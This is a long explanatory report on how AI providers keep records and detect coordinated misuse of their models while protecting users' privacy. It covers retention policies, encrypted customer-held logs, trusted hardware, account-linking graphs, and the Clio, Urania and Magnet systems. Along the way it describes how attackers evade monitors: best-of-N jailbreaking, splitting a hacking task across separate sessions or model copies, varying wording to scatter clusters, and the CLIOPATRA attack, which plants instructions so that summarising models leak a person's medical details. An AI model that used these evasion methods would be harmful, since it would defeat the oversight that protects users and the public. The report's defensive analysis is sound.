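| Send conversations to another provider | Legitimate interests in the EU and UK; consent, self-protection or CISA 2015 in the US | Necessity in the EU and UK; disclosure ban in the US | Low, except for cyberattacks in the US |
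| Warn the authorities of danger to life | Vital interests in the EU and UK; emergency exception in the US | Judging the danger correctly | High |
| Report other suspected crimes | Legal duty or individual report in the EU; crime prevention in the UK; narrow exceptions in the US | *Meta* ruling in the EU; disclosure ban in the US | Low to medium, higher in the UK |
| Scan at the government's direction, US | Warrant or specific statute | Fourth Amendment | Low without a warrant |

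## Deciding what records to keep and who holds them

Data protection law sets no fixed period for keeping records, so each provider has to decide how much history its monitoring needs and justify that decision. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI set different rules for their business customers on how much history to keep. By September, both had announced systems that leave stored conversations with the customer and let the provider's software search them for misuse.

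### Why detection needs a memory

A monitor that checks each request and then discards it gives request *x* a score *s*(*x*) and acts if the score passes a threshold *t*. It misses a project with any number of requests if every one of them scores below *t*. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. A request to list the open ports on a server gets the same score whether it comes from an administrator or an intruder, so a threshold low enough to catch the intruder also catches the administrator. The monitor could tell the two apart only by using the requests before and after that one.

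Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The model refuses nearly all of these prompts, and a monitor that checks each one in isolation can't connect them. Being able to look back an hour would let it detect that one account had asked for the same thing 500 times.

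A system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). The system does not have to remember the text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and a history of high scores would probably expose a best-of-N attack. Score histories would help much less against the espionage group that split its attacks into legitimate-looking jobs, because its long list of low scores would look like an ordinary programmer's.

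Stored text also lets a provider check past use for attack methods discovered later. If a security company publishes a new method, a provider that keeps text for 30 days can check whether anyone used its model that way during that period. A provider that keeps only scores can find only what its classifiers could already detect.

A patient actor can wait out a retention window of any length. A 30-day window would cover the two requests, made two weeks apart, in the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. It would not cover all of Alibaba's distillation campaign, which ran from May to July, but a monitor can usually recognise a project from part of it. A European regulator asking whether 30 days is necessary would want a comparison with 7 or 90 days, which Anthropic's policy does not include.

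### Current retention periods

OpenAI and Anthropic both usually keep records for 30 days, with open-ended exceptions. OpenAI keeps API customers' abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models. *Zero data retention*, from the French company Mistral, describes the company's narrower form of ZDR, which is for API calls that don't need anything stored between requests.

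| Service | What the provider keeps for safety | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions for law and protection from harm |
| OpenAI API, ZDR | No customer content, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | No fixed period for flagged images |
| OpenAI API, "Safety Retention" | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | No fixed period |
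| ChatGPT, consumer plans | Chats | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions for security, fraud and legal duties |
| Anthropic, covered models | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days, longer if flagged, under investigation or required by law |
| Anthropic, other models under ZDR | Classifier results, and content where needed to obey the law or combat misuse | No fixed period |
| Mistral API, ZDR | No inputs or outputs | Only as long as it takes to generate the output |

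Neither Anthropic's covered-model policy nor OpenAI's API documentation sets a maximum period for flagged conversations, including those a classifier flagged by mistake.

Providers also store text for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's API can save a conversation so that an application can resume it later, and those records stay until the customer deletes them. A firm that has arranged for OpenAI to keep no safety logs may still have years of conversations stored there because its developers used this feature. Zero data retention (ZDR) switches off some of this storage, but several OpenAI services keep such records even when a customer has ZDR.

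### The dispute of 2026

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule took effect on 9 June 2026, with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards, particularly for cyberattacks and biology, while Mythos goes only to approved partners. Anthropic called them "covered models", meaning models capable enough to need additional safeguards, and required retention wherever customers used them, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

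The rule changed nothing for most customers, since Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to switch on retention in a separate workspace or do without the new models. Anthropic tried to reassure them about access. By default none of its staff could read the stored text, but a small set of approved reviewers could open it, for example after an automated flag. A log they could not alter recorded every access.

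These controls did not address customers' main objections. Anthropic later acknowledged that a company that adds another "trusted data vendor" has to notify all its customers, change contracts, and arrange for storage and audits. Regulated firms also wanted their own cleared staff to review any flags. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses complained the rule made it hard to use the strongest models with sensitive information.

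OpenAI took advantage of this discontent on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) as a way to look for patterns while keeping ZDR. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two policies as rivals, but the companies agreed that single checks were inadequate. Gogia said they disagreed about evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the case records and the provider to hold the alert.

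On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Under EFS, customers hold the records instead of Anthropic. Willing describes this as backing away from the retention requirement, but The Stack, a technology news site, points out that customers must still store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor.

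Until EFS is ready, however, eligible customers may use Fable with ordinary ZDR. In June Anthropic argued that models this capable needed a retention window, but in September it agreed to run them without one for the customers who had objected. The concession is limited to customers' internal business applications, though the makers of some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers on agreed terms. Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic. The concession is a reasonable risk to take with well-known companies, but it also shows how much commercial pressure can affect a safety policy.

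Neither system had reached general use by early December. OpenAI began releasing PSP in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's API documentation now lists PSP as an option for approved customers. Anthropic's list of covered models, which includes the models of 9 November, still describes EFS as being introduced. Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased release to eligible customers and does not guarantee applicants access. No public figures show how many organisations use either system or how much misuse either has detected.

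### How the designs work

Suppose an employee at a bank that uses PSP with ZDR sends a prompt and the model replies. According to Convective, which summarises OpenAI's implementation guide, the system stores the exchange only if a safety classifier refers it for further checks or a sampling policy selects it. The system encrypts the prompt and reply and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon or Microsoft servers, where they expire after 30 days. The bank must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to where they are stored.

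Automated systems then examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, the bank gets the full alert and OpenAI gets its category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate with its own records and, if it disagrees, appeal by sending OpenAI relevant material.

Under EFS, Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the bank's traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. The flags go to the bank's staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. The bank also pays its cloud provider for the storage.

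| | Anthropic's standard 30 days | EFS | PSP with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | Anthropic, or the cloud service in some cases | Customer's cloud account, if it chooses | Customer's cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, with customer-managed keys as an option | Customer, if it chooses | With customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt |
| What the software reads | Retained prompts and outputs | Rolling window of traffic | Referred and sampled exchanges |
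| Who sees the flag | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full, OpenAI by category and severity |
| Who may read flagged content | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic | Customer's staff |
| Who can act on the flag | Anthropic | Customer; Anthropic's role is not spelled out | OpenAI and the customer |

The rule for choosing which exchanges to store could be a serious weakness in PSP. Coordinated misuse consists largely of requests that no classifier would refer, so those requests are stored only if the sampling policy picks them, and a retained window is much less useful if it misses most of the pattern. If a project consists of 40 harmless-looking requests and the policy samples 5% of traffic at random, the record would hold two of the 40 on average, with a 13% chance of holding none. If the purpose becomes clear only from two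 particular requests read together, the chance that both are in the record is 0.05², or one in 400. The 5% rate is invented, and a policy could sample more heavily once an account looks suspicious.

With customer-managed keys, OpenAI generates a data key that encrypts the content, while the customer's cloud service controls a master key. In this kind of arrangement, the master key encrypts the data key, and software must have the customer's service unlock the data key before it can read the content. The customer can refuse, and can usually keep a log of the requests. Once a program has the data key, it can read everything that key protects. Control of the keys therefore determines who can start reading, but separate safeguards are needed to limit what the software does with the text.

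OpenAI also has a version, called Private Retention with PSP (formerly "Eyes Off"), for customers it no longer allows to use ZDR with a particular model. OpenAI stores their encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review "unless required by applicable law", which implies that someone can decrypt it if a court demands it. OpenAI reserves the right to impose this arrangement on specific customers after written notice, so its commitment to ZDR is less absolute than the August announcement suggested.

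### What trusted hardware proves

Both companies promise that software will read the records and staff will not. Neither announcement explains how an outsider could check this. One way is to use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory so that the computer's operating system and administrators cannot see what a program inside it is doing.

A customer can use remote attestation to confirm which program is running inside the protected environment. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of its code, then signs a report containing that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The customer's key service checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs, and releases the decryption key only if they match. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential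 computing* describes the same sequence for protecting a company's model from the operator of the machine it runs on. It adds that graphics processors need the same protection as the main processor, because large models run on them.

To detect misuse, the protected program could decrypt a customer's records, compare them, and release only an alert giving a category and a severity level. With 16 categories and 4 severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each carries at most 6 bits, less than one character of ordinary text. A program designed to leak data could still reveal more by sending many alerts or varying their timing, so a customer would also want a limit on how often the program can send them.

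Attestation proves that particular code is running on genuine hardware, but somebody still has to inspect the source to check that it is harmless and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving language models from such hardware, considers this approach far more practical than purely cryptographic methods but criticises what large companies have published. Google's version is hard to verify because Google releases neither the source code nor a compiled program to inspect. Anthropic's white paper gives only a high-level overview. Even with open code, the customer has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine.

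Customers want to inspect the software that monitors for misuse, but some of them may be attackers who would study its classifier to find ways around it. A provider could instead let an independent auditor examine the code and vouch for its fingerprint. The auditor would have to work quickly, because the classifier needs updating when attackers change their methods, and every update changes the fingerprint.

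In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks without routine human access. He lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. A trust boundary separates the components a customer must trust from those it can check or lock out. In PSP, the stored copy can be made inaccessible to OpenAI, but the customer must still trust whatever handles the readable prompt before encryption and whatever reads the record afterwards.

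### Linking customers whose records are kept apart

Anthropic justified retention by the need to correlate activity across time and accounts. Storing each customer's records separately still allows comparison across time but may prevent comparison across accounts. For example, if 200 business customers are all fronts for one laboratory, each might send 150 versions of the same prompt. One customer's 150 prompts look like a batch job at a data company. All 30,000 together look like distillation, but a program that reads only one customer's records at a time cannot count them together.

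The provider still has other evidence. OpenAI classes billing information, account details and usage statistics as "system data", separate from customer content. Anthropic keeps classifier results under its ordinary ZDR terms. Providers would therefore still have records of shared payment methods and synchronised traffic, which exposed DeepSeek's accounts. OpenAI could also notice if 40 customers sharing a payment card all triggered the same category of alert in one week. It would lose evidence from the wording of prompts, such as the repetition that alerted Anthropic to distillation.

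OpenAI says it developed PSP partly because of the risk of coordination across accounts. It promises to find patterns across "related interactions", but does not explain in its announcement whether interactions from two different customers can count as related. Anthropic is equally vague about EFS. One of its launch customers, the programming-agent company Cognition, expects that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side", which, taken literally, would rule out most comparison with other customers. To compare the wording of prompts across customers, each store would have to release a coded fingerprint of its prompts, or all the customers would have to release their keys to one protected program. OpenAI has promised to receive only the category and severity, and either method would expose more than that.

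Requiring approval for zero data retention (ZDR) reduces the danger of leaving records with customers, because a laboratory that can open 20,000 fraudulent accounts would struggle to pass 20,000 reviews. Abusers are more likely to go through a single approved company that resells access to many users. The biology platform, for example, reached Claude partly through a zero-retention service.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

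Sending flags to the customer works well if the customer is the victim of a dishonest employee or a thief using stolen credentials. The customer's security team knows which staff were on duty and whether a test of its defences was planned, so it can judge a flag better than a reviewer at Anthropic.

If the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse, a flag shows the people under suspicion which activity the software detected, and they can adjust their next attempt. A reseller unaware of its users' plans may also hesitate to cut off a large account. Anthropic states that its employees need not review flags under EFS, but it has not made clear whether it receives enough information to act when a customer does nothing. If it doesn't, the system offers little protection against dishonest customers, although it still provides security for honest ones.

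PSP deals with this better because OpenAI also learns the category and severity and can restrict the account. But OpenAI has to decide with little evidence, because it cannot read the exchange. "Offensive cyber activity, high severity" could describe a criminal or a company hired to test a bank's defences. An innocent customer can share its records to clear itself, but OpenAI can't rely on this because a guilty customer can share only the records that make it look innocent.

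A customer who controls the storage account could also delete an incriminating record or block access to it. OpenAI's index should at least show that a record is missing, and the provider could then suspend service. The Stack reports that EFS customers can apply their own retention policies, which would be a problem if a customer could choose to keep records for only two days.

For severe risks, OpenAI has a fallback called Safety Retention, which lets it end zero data retention (ZDR) for a specific customer's use of a model, keep what its classifiers flag, and have people read it. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing first. Honest companies need that notice to protect their own clients, but it would also give a criminal time to move elsewhere before OpenAI stored anything.

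### Consumers

These options are for organisations. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that PSP excludes ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, which never had ZDR. Anthropic's consumer plans also retain conversations, and EFS does not cover them. Someone asking about their own illness may therefore have weaker privacy protection than a bank drafting marketing copy.

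Part of the difference has practical reasons. Few individuals have a cloud storage account or the time to investigate alerts, and anyone can open a consumer account under a false name. If an account's only user were also the only recipient of its flags, that person would get advance warning. A provider could still limit its own access by encrypting consumer chats, restricting human reading to flagged material, and recording each access in a log that staff cannot change. Anthropic already promises business customers much of this for covered models, and extending it to everyone would not require users to run any storage.

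### The choices open to a provider

A provider can discard content after each request, which protects users best against leaks, curious staff and court orders. It must then rely on real-time checks and metadata to find coordinated misuse. This is defensible for less capable models, and Anthropic still allows it for models below its covered tier. Tying retention to capability also fits the legal requirement of necessity, because the provider keeps more only where undetected misuse would do more harm. A company could go further and adopt a standard such as OpenPCC, which the Cloud Security Alliance presents on its website. OpenPCC hides prompts from all participants and prevents payment and timing analysis from revealing users' identities. That would serve a journalist or dissident well, but it would remove most of the evidence for linking accounts.

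Keeping classifier results and discarding the text is a compromise that costs little and can reveal repeated attempts to break a safeguard. But nobody can recheck an old score when someone disputes it, so a provider that does this should not ban people based on scores alone.

Detection works best when the provider keeps full records, because the same software can compare all accounts and a reviewer can read what it finds. Full retention suits resellers, new accounts and customers whose identity the provider has not confirmed. However, thieves can steal the stored records, and courts can demand them, as the order to preserve OpenAI's logs showed. Keeping the records for a short fixed period and limiting staff access reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

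A hospital or bank with its own security team is better off holding the records itself, as long as the provider also receives the category and severity of each alert. The contract should set a minimum retention period and let the provider suspend access if records disappear. It should also say whether and how the provider may compare the customer's activity with that of others. A customer that resells access should not qualify on the same terms, because it would receive flags about its own paying customers.

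## Finding linked accounts without reading every conversation

Detecting coordinated misuse requires working out which accounts belong to the same actor. No provider could hire enough people to read every conversation, and most users would object if one tried. Software can do most of this work instead. Some methods need only metadata, while others process the text of conversations but may show staff only a summary of what thousands of people wrote.

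### Metadata

A shared payment card, device or network address, or activity at the same times, can link two accounts before any software reads a prompt. Anthropic identified the laboratories behind the distillation campaigns mostly from such links, and The Hacker News (2026) lists correlated network addresses and signs of shared infrastructure among the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company also compares each account with typical usage, looking for signs such as sudden spikes in activity, and checks its records against outside reports of attacks.

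| Signal | What it can reveal about an innocent user | Why unrelated users share it | How an offender avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Employer, household, who pays for whom | Company cards, family cards, resellers | Prepaid, virtual or stolen cards |
| Device fingerprint (browser, fonts, screen size and similar details) | A second account under another name | Identical school or office laptops, library computers | Fresh virtual machines |
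| Network address | Approximate location, workplace, who lives together | Campus networks, mobile carriers, VPNs | Proxies that send traffic through other people's home connections |
| Timing | Working hours, sleep, time zone | Classes, office hours, scheduled jobs | Random delays |

Each signal has an innocent explanation. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* attributes the synchronised traffic that exposed DeepSeek to load balancing, spreading work over several accounts or machines so that none is overloaded. Ordinary software companies do this every day. Metadata can also be incomplete. Anthropic says resellers spread their traffic across its own service and third-party cloud platforms, and a cloud company that bills the customer may have better payment records than the AI provider.

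### Graphs of accounts

A provider can combine these signals in a graph, where each account is a point and a line connects any two accounts that share an attribute. An investigator can start from one banned account and follow the lines to others, or software can search the graph for groups of accounts with unusually many links between them.

Some shared attributes are much better evidence of a link than others, and one simple way to weight them is by rarity. If *n* of a provider's *N* accounts have an attribute, a link through it scores log₂(*N*/*n*). With 100 million accounts, a card used by four of them scores 24.6, a campus network address used by 20,000 scores 12.3, and a browser version used by 10 million scores 3.3. Adding up the scores for a pair of accounts makes sense only if the attributes are independent. A couple who live together may share a network address, a card and a tablet,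 so their total is very high even though all three links have the same cause.

Long chains of links are also misleading. Suppose a student shares a dormitory's network address with a classmate, the classmate's father pays for the classmate's account and a sister's with the same card, and the sister works in an office with 300 colleagues. The graph then connects the student to hundreds of strangers in three steps. A provider can reduce this problem by ignoring common attributes, requiring two unrelated links, and deleting old links, since network addresses are reassigned over time.

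Resold access is harder to deal with. The graph can expose a reseller's network, which Anthropic calls a "hydra cluster", but only evidence about content can distinguish a customer copying the model from one doing homework. Even without content, the graph is sensitive because it shows who lives, works and travels together.

### Similar prompts

Software can compare texts by turning each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Requests for the same thing get similar embeddings even when they are worded differently, so a provider can look for accounts whose prompts form a tight cluster.

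Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested this on divided cyberattacks. They first built an attack in which a weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, split up a hacking exercise and gave the pieces to separate copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, presented as ordinary engineering jobs. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone but solved 37 to 40% of them with this help. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught the divided attack only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

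Their own monitor first gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It then calculates the request's embedding and compares it with the centres of the existing clusters, which contain requests from all users. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. When a cluster has collected enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether they form an attack. About 99% of traffic never reaches this last step and is hardly delayed.

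With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor detected 81 to 87% of campaigns while wrongly refusing 2.4 to 3.1% of harmless conversations, and the standard monitor detected 75% at a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor detected 66% and the standard one 55%, both while refusing 1.5% of harmless conversations. Both monitors detected a smaller share of campaigns in the second test, and a large provider has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

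Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could spread an attack over several clusters, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to search a group of related clusters. The testers also showed that the method catches people who try ordinary jailbreaks, because these people reuse variations of the same prompt when they switch accounts. The earlier *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* also found that clustering across conversations helps, but that divided attacks still often get through.

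Innocent users produce similar prompts too. A class of students may paste in the same assignment, and thousands of customers may use an app that sends the same instructions with every request. Comparing prompts also intrudes on privacy more than comparing metadata does, because software has to process everyone's text. Storing only the embeddings protects users only partly, since researchers can often reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding.

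### Clio: summaries that people read in aggregate

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain the system in *Clio* (2024). It works in five main steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, in which language, and how concerning the request was on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers are called facets. The model's instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details.
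2. Software calculates an embedding of each summary and groups similar ones with k-means, an algorithm that places *k* centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster, along with similar summaries from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
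5. Another model grades each description for privacy and removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can move from a broad topic to a narrow one. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so large-scale analysis is affordable.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. On a second set about harmful topics, it was right 84% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to misuse, though they attribute part of the drop to the model's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful examples. About 10% of a sample of 5,000 real conversations contained identifying information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. A model made these privacy judgments, and it had been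 right 98% of the time on a separate test.

Clio exposed three kinds of coordinated abuse. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single request broke the rules. In another, a group of accounts used the same complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. In the third, several accounts resold access to Claude. In each case, authorised staff investigated the accounts before Anthropic removed them. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text.

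Anthropic ran Clio differently to get these results. For research, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* promises that employees get no access to raw conversations. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. The privacy figures therefore describe the research version, while the enforcement version relies on access controls. Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone. It also keeps *k* secret, because offenders could use it to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out before it formed its own cluster. Clio detects only patterns, so it can't be used to find a single extreme request.

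#### An attack on the summaries

Clio's research protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how an outsider could defeat them. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their disease. The attacker writes conversations that mention these facts, to get them into the same cluster as the target's, and hides instructions in them for the summarising models to repeat the medical details. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations, so the cluster survives only if the target's conversation joins it. The published description may then name the disease.

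The researchers tested the attack on a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed with real public ones. It recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong when it gave a confident answer. Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which three outside institutions studied Claude usage with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic published data from the pilot in August 2026. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the data and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

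The two sides disagree about whether anyone could plant the conversations. Anthropic considers this impractical because it announces the sampling period only afterwards and draws a small random sample from a very large amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher would know a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send models millions of requests. Sampling does protect individuals, because an attack can only work if the target's own conversation is also drawn. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attack on a particular conversation fails at least 99.9% of the time. Users would lose this protection if a provider published summaries of all its traffic.

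### Urania and differential privacy

Google's researchers wanted a guarantee that didn't depend on a model's obedience. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, based their system on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change what a system publishes. Take two datasets, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised system *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*,

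Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the output about whether a given record was in the data. With ε = 1, including the record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Systems enforce this limit by adding random noise to what they calculate.

Like Clio, Urania first summarises and embeds conversations, but it places the cluster centres with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size falls below a threshold. For each conversation sampled from the remaining clusters, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of around 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then describes each cluster using only the most frequent keywords. Because that model never reads a conversation or its summary,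 an instruction planted in a conversation cannot reach it.

This protection removes a lot of detail. Without noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics found by a simplified Clio. Coverage fell to 72% at the weakest privacy setting and 8% at the strongest, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The three main ε values add up to 16 at the weakest setting, and e¹⁶ is almost nine million, so the formal guarantee there is very weak. Model graders chose the private descriptions 62 to 70% of the time but gave both kinds average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

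*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google has since used the method on its own users' prompts about images. *SHIP* (2026) uses Urania as one of five strictly private methods for comparison, so some researchers are now competing to improve on it.

#### Why the guarantee limits a search for wrongdoers

If a provider applies differential privacy to each user's whole history, the protection also hides the accounts it wants to find. Let *f* be the probability that the system would list an account as suspicious if it had none of that account's data. Differential privacy limits the probability of listing the account when its data is included to e^ε · *f* + δ. With ε = 1 and *f* = 0.1%, even the most blatant offender has at most about a 0.27% chance of being listed. Raising that chance to 90% would require an ε of at least 6.8, since e^6.8 is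 about 900, and innocent users would get the same weak privacy guarantee.

Urania has the same limit by design. It releases cluster descriptions but never the list of which conversations belong to each cluster. Investigators need that list, but releasing it would break the privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy can still reveal that a campaign exists. If 1,000 accounts start asking for the same thing, a count with ε = 1 rises by 1,000, while the added noise usually changes it by only one or two. A provider could watch such counts for sudden growth and let authorised staff examine the underlying data only when there is a reason. That examination would fall outside the privacy guarantee and need its own rules. Watching counts would miss small groups, and Urania's fixed keywords could miss a new method of attack. Urania also protects only one conversation at a time, so someone with hundreds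 gets much weaker protection than someone with one. Liu and colleagues leave protection of a user's whole history to future work.

### A record of what each account has obtained

Other methods build a record of each account instead of relying on aggregation. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to monitor for cyber misuse and for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then examines the summaries together for account-level problems.

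In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a more compact record. Experts divide an attack into its parts. A phishing attack, for instance, might need a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a website. After each session, a model reads only the AI's outputs and marks each part as 1 if the user obtained it and 0 if not. The account's record is the logical OR of all its sessions, so a part obtained once stays marked. The system flags the account when its record includes a set fraction of the parts of any one attack.

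In Isak and Dressman's tests on nine models, dividing a harmful task made it easier to complete. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time in a single prompt, 26% over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when split across separate sessions. Two of the models did not show this weakness. A detector that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet found 75%. Magnet's overall score implies that about 95% of its flags were correct, but the test set was balanced. If half the cases were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3.6 million accounts at a service with 100 million.

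The record contains no text, which helps privacy, but its marks never expire. Over a year of normal work, a web developer could accumulate marks for every part of a phishing attack. Deleting old marks would help such users, but it would also help an attacker who works slowly. Magnet also tracks only one user ID at a time, so an attacker can escape it by opening more accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest joining records through payment methods, devices or network addresses, but this would bring back the false links described above.

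### Why rare misuse produces mostly false flags

Experiments contain a much higher proportion of misuse than a provider's real traffic, which makes detectors look better than they would be in practice. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's 100 million accounts belong to a campaign, and the provider's detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That false-positive rate is much lower than the error rates in the experiments above. The detector would still flag about 100,000 innocent accounts along with 900 from the campaign, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

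Now suppose the provider pursues a flag only if the account is linked to another flagged account, and that this requirement keeps 80% of the true flags and 0.2% of the false ones. About 720 true flags and 200 false ones remain, so 78% of the flags are now correct. The improvement is so large because the link is assumed to be 400 times as common among the true flags as among the false ones. But the provider now misses 280 campaign accounts instead of 100.

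The 0.2% is realistic only if innocent users have very few links. If false flags fall at random, an innocent user with links to *m* other innocent accounts has a 1 − 0.999ᵐ chance that at least one of them is also flagged. The table shows how quickly this chance grows with *m*, with the number of true flags fixed at 720.

| Links per innocent user | False flags that remain | Share of remaining flags that are correct |
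|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 78% |
| 20 | 1,980 | 27% |
| 100 | 9,520 | 7% |
| 500 | 39,360 | 2% |

A small office on one network can produce 20 links, and a dormitory can produce 500. A provider that counts every shared network address would therefore lose most of the benefit, which is a strong reason to count only rare attributes.

In reality, false flags are not spread randomly across accounts either. If 2,000 students on a security course do the same hacking exercise from the same campus, the detector may flag all of them, and each will have links to the others. Adding these 2,000 to the original 200 false flags lowers the share of correct flags from 78% to 25%. A reviewer who mistakes the course for a campaign could ban the whole class.

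### Checking identity instead

A provider can also ask users to prove who they are, which makes it harder to open many accounts and may reduce the need to examine what they write. Anthropic began doing this for some users in April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that the company cited abuse prevention, policy enforcement and legal duties. Users photograph a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic has not said what share of users will face the check.

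An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that Persona creates a template of the user's facial geometry, which counts as biometric data.

The check works best against campaigns that need many accounts. If a verified account cost $50 on the black market (an invented price), replacing 20,000 accounts would cost $1 million. A small group of hackers who needed ten accounts would pay only $500, which would hardly discourage them.

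Some people would certainly sell verified accounts. Criminals already pay people for the use of bank accounts opened with genuine documents, and the same people could verify an AI account and hand over the password. They would pass the check because the document would be real and their face would match it. Resellers could recruit such people in large numbers, and asking for another selfie later would catch only those who had lost touch with the buyer. The provider also can't tell what a user intends from a verified name, so it still has to monitor content for severe harms.

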